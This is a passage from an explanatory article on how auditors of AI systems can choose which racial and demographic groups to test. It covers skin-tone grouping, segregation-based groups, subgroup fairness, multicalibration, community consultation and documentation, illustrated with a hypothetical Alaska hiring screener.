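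An earlier paper with the same first author, *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022), recommends testing more widely, generally on every group for which there are data. The researchers trained models on 2018 census survey data from California, using five methods meant to make predictions fairer. In one experiment they labelled Asian and Pacific Islander people at three levels of detail, and different methods worked best with different levels, in ways that were hard to predict. They therefore recommend that developers choose groups for training by combining knowledge of the subject with experiments.

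They also warn against reporting only the largest gap between any two groups. Suppose one screener selects 50 per cent of White, 45 per cent of Asian and 40 per cent of Alaska Native applicants, while another selects 40, 45 and 50 per cent. Both have a largest gap of 10 points, but the first favours White applicants and the second favours Alaska Native applicants. In the California data, groups with better real outcomes, such as higher incomes, tended to get more accurate positive predictions, even from models trained to be fair.

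The two papers conflict less than they seem to. An auditor may as well test every group in a compliance audit, where adding one takes almost no extra work, but context can help decide which groups to prioritize in a paired-prompt test, where each group takes more work.

### Skin tone instead of race

Auditors of image-processing systems can measure appearance directly. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify a person's gender from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist sorted the faces into the six Fitzpatrick skin types, a scale doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker.

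The programs misidentified the gender of darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The test included about 270 darker-skinned women, so the margin of error is roughly ±6 points, far too small to explain the difference.

The main advantage of grouping people by skin tone is that it can be closer than race to the cause of the error. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that default camera settings expose lighter skin better, which could make darker faces harder to analyse whatever race the person reports. But the Fitzpatrick scale is skewed towards lighter skin. Three of its six types can apply to people seen as White, which leaves fairly coarse divisions for the rest of the world.

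Skin tone and race don't match one to one, which causes practical problems for audits that use both. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a tool that makes image generators produce a more varied set of people. It turns a prompt such as "a doctor" into several prompts that each name a race, in proportions that the user sets or a language model looks up. In one example, the target for doctors is 55.2 per cent White, 19.7 per cent Asian, 5.8 per cent Black and 19.3 per cent "other". Nizam and Davis then measure the skin tone of the faces, because they don't think anyone can reliably read race from a picture.

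When the target is a mix of skin tones, they can calculate how far the images miss it:

alignment error = sum of (observed share − target share)² over all skin-tone groups

Suppose the target is one third each of light, medium and dark skin, and a generator produces two thirds light, one third medium and none dark. The error is (1/3)² + 0² + (1/3)², or about 0.22. This error isn't calculated when the target is a mix of races, because a target of 19.7 per cent Asian people doesn't specify skin tones. The only result that can be reported then is whether the faces became lighter or darker overall.

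An audit by race can also miss differences in treatment by skin tone within a racial group. *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2019) cites evidence that US schools and the criminal justice system treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones. But people with the same skin tone may also face different treatment. Mickel notes that hair texture and facial features also affect whether people in Latin America see someone as Black.

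The screener in Alaska doesn't use photographs, so its auditor would have no skin tones to measure. Even for a tool that scores video interviews, grouping by skin tone could put Alaska Native, Asian and Hispanic applicants in the same band and hide a bias against only one of those groups.

### Groups inferred from segregation

Benthall and Haynes want to replace racial categories because they think using these categories helps perpetuate them. In their account, society assigns people to races and then separates them by neighbourhood, school and job. The groups then have different opportunities and outcomes, which reinforce the categories. Benthall and Haynes propose finding the separated groups directly, without asking anyone's race.

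The usual measure of segregation, the dissimilarity index, compares where two groups live:

D = ½ × sum over neighbourhoods of |share of all White people who live there − share of all Black people who live there|

If 80 per cent of a town's White people and 20 per cent of its Black people live in one neighbourhood, and everyone else lives in another, D is ½ × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.6. A value of 0 means that the groups are spread evenly, and 1 means complete separation. But an auditor has to know everyone's race to calculate it. The method that Benthall and Haynes propose avoids this:

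1. Describe each person by a list of yes-or-no features related to appearance, social class and national origin.
2. Add up the features of everyone in each neighbourhood and put the totals on a common scale.
3. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the combination of features that varies most between neighbourhoods.
4. Score each person on that combination and split people into two groups at a chosen cut-off.

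A similar method works on social networks, using pairs of connected people instead of neighbourhoods.

This method is attractive because its groups fit the place and can change with it. An auditor could discover a group that faces segregation but appears on no official list. In Alaska, the method might put people from mostly Alaska Native villages in one group and people in the cities in another.

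But the result would depend heavily on the features. National origin would barely distinguish Alaska Natives from White Alaskans, since most people in both groups were born in the United States. If neighbourhoods differed most by class, the method would mainly separate richer applicants from poorer ones.

Benthall and Haynes did not test the method, and they acknowledge that the groups it finds may not resemble racial groups. They suggest checking the groups against people's reported race, but they would also welcome an unfamiliar group as a possible discovery, which makes it hard to say when the method has failed. The method also requires detailed personal data on the local population, which an employer is unlikely to have and perhaps should not collect.

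### Automatic search over many subgroups

An auditor can have a computer search thousands of groups for the ones a system treats worst, instead of choosing a few in advance. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) show how checking only a short list of groups can miss unfair treatment. In their example, half the population is Black and half is White, with equal numbers of men and women in each group. A system approves only Black men and White women, so an audit that checks race and sex separately would find equal approval rates.

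| Selection rate | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can show no gap in an audit by race or in an audit by gender and still reject every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party. A milder version occurs in practice. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 paper, reports that common methods for making models fairer often equalize results for each characteristic separately but leave large gaps for combinations of them.

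Kearns and colleagues define subgroup fairness as a limit that every group in a large collection has to meet:

group's share of the population × |overall selection rate − group's selection rate| ≤ γ

The collection could be every combination of race, sex and age group. The auditor chooses the limit γ (gamma). A second version compares false positive rates instead of selection rates.

This definition uses group size as a weight. The table shows how far a group's selection rate can differ from the overall rate when γ is 0.01.

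| Group | Share of population | Largest gap allowed |
|---|---|---|
| White, United States | 61.6% | 1.6 points |
| Black, United States | 12.4% | 8 points |
| Asian, United States | 6.0% | 17 points |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, United States | 1.1% | 91 points |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, United States | 0.2% | any gap |
| American Indian or Alaska Native, Alaska | about 15% | 7 points |

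A national system that selected half of all applicants but no Native Americans would pass, because 0.011 × 0.5 is only 0.0055. The same system would fail in Alaska, where the product is 0.075.

Kearns and colleagues defend the weight as statistically necessary because nobody can estimate a tiny group's rate precisely. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky object that it gives the least importance to underrepresented groups, which should arguably be the focus. The objection seems right for an audit, because an auditor can report a margin of error without treating a large gap as acceptable when it harms few people.

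The search is difficult because the number of groups grows quickly with each added characteristic. By the count Kearns and colleagues use, 18 yes-or-no characteristics define 2¹⁸ groups, or 262,144. They prove that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can always find a badly treated group. In practice, an auditor can train a simple model to predict the system's decisions from protected characteristics alone, such as race, sex and age. If the model does clearly better than always guessing the most common decision, the pattern it learned describes a group the system treats differently.

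The auditor still has to limit which groups count. Any system that makes mistakes is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong, so an unlimited search would find unfairness in every such system. Kearns and colleagues therefore search only groups that can be defined by a fairly simple rule based on protected characteristics.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, apply a similar idea to predicted probabilities. A screener is calibrated if about 70 per cent of the applicants it gives a 70 per cent chance of doing well in the job would in fact do well. Multicalibration requires this to hold within every group in a large collection. For every group S and every score v:

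|v − average true probability among members of S with score v| ≤ α

Here α (alpha) is the error the auditor will tolerate. The full definition also allows larger errors for a small fraction of each group.

Suppose half of a group's members would certainly succeed in the job and the other half would certainly fail. A screener that gives all of them a 50 per cent chance is calibrated for the group as a whole, but it disadvantages the qualified half. If the qualified half is one of the groups in the collection, multicalibration requires the screener to give its members a chance close to 100 per cent.

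Size enters here as a minimum. The guarantee covers only groups that make up at least a chosen share of the population, and the data needed to train such a model rise steeply as that share falls. In the bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove, the number of examples grows with:

log(number of groups) / (minimum share)^1.5

Going from 10 groups to 1,000 triples the amount of data required. Lowering the minimum share from 15 per cent to 1.1 per cent, Native Americans' shares of the population in Alaska and in the whole country, multiplies it by about 50. Including smaller groups therefore requires much more extra data than increasing the number of groups.

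Multicalibration barely reduces accuracy, so a company has less reason to resist it. But it can't correct unfair data. If managers have underrated Alaska Native employees for years, a screener that accurately predicts managers' ratings will repeat the bias and still pass.

For the employer in Alaska, a search might show that the screener treats Alaska Native women over 40 worst, a group that few auditors would think to test. The auditor needs only the screener's decisions and applicants' characteristics to compare selection rates. Comparing false positive rates or testing for multicalibration also requires knowing who would have done well in the job, which the employer learns only about the people it hired.

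A search also can't divide people more finely than the data do. If the application form offers only "American Indian or Alaska Native" and records nothing else that distinguishes Yup'ik from Tlingit applicants, no method can separate them. A single employer may have too few applicants for such a search, though a company that sells the screener to many employers could combine their data.

### Choice by the people affected

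Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that when organizations collect data on race, communities can lose the power to define what counts as unfair treatment. One remedy they consider is participatory data governance, which gives people a say in how an organization collects and uses data about them. Communities could also have a say in which groups an audit tests. In Alaska, an auditor could ask tribal organizations, unions and immigrant associations which groups to include. These organizations might also know which surnames, schools or village names reveal an applicant's background.

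The US census offers an example, from outside AI auditing, of affected people changing a category scheme. Benthall and Haynes describe how interracial parents pressed institutions to officially recognize their children's mixed identity. In 2000, the census let people mark more than one race for the first time.

People don't always want narrower categories. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky trace the category "Asian Pacific Islander" to a late-1960s effort, inspired by the Black civil rights movement, to unite disparate groups. A broad category can strengthen a political coalition and still hide gaps in an audit, so an auditor should explain what the groups are for before asking people to choose them.

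Consultation may also improve the data. Andrus and Villeneuve note that self-identification probably gives the most accurate labels, but that many people won't share sensitive information unless they support the purpose. Applicants may be more willing to answer if an organization they trust helped design the audit.

The difficulty with consulting groups is deciding who speaks for them. A small or scattered group may have no established organization to consult. Members of a group may also disagree, and an employer can choose to consult people who are unlikely to object. Consultation is therefore better used to add groups to an audit than to justify leaving any out.

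### How to record the choice

Auditors can combine these approaches, but they need to tell readers what they did. Mickel proposes CIRCSheets, a set of questions for people who build datasets and models. The questions cover which racial categories the developers used and why, who decided each person's category, and how the developers classified multiracial people. They also cover whom the categories might hide, where people will use the system, and which members of the affected communities the developers consulted.

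Mickel applied the questions to the COMPAS data on defendants in Florida. The data come with no explanation of why the categories were chosen or who assigned people to them. Middle Eastern defendants were most likely labelled Caucasian, and Pacific Islanders were probably labelled "Other".

To show why vague categories matter, Mickel trained six models to predict reoffending, each on a different mix of racial groups from the same data. Four of the mixes would fit the description "White and non-White". Two of the models trained on those four mixes wrongly predicted that 22.8 per cent of Hispanic people who did not reoffend would do so, while the other two did so for 15.8 per cent. A reader who knew only that the categories were "White and non-White" couldn't tell which rate to expect.

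The experiment is weaker evidence than those percentages suggest, because they correspond to 13 and 9 people out of 57, a difference of only four. All six models also scored 100 per cent accuracy for Asian and Native American defendants, probably mainly because there were so few of them. The case for documentation doesn't depend on the experiment, since nobody can repeat or interpret a comparison without knowing who was in each group.

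CIRCSheets cover the category scheme in detail. An audit report also needs to state the selection rule and its consequences. For the screener in Alaska, with invented numbers, the record could be as short as this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Category scheme | The application form's list, which follows the 1997 federal races and adds Hispanic and Two or More Races. Applicants chose their own category. |
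| Selection rule | Test every category with at least 100 of the year's 3,000 applicants. |
| Groups omitted | Pacific Islander applicants (40 people) and Middle Eastern or North African applicants (number unknown). |
| Reason | There were too few Pacific Islander applicants for a reliable rate. The form counts Middle Eastern and North African applicants as White. |
| What the result cannot show | Whether the screener treats either omitted group fairly, or whether it treats Yup'ik, Iñupiaq and Tlingit applicants differently from one another. |
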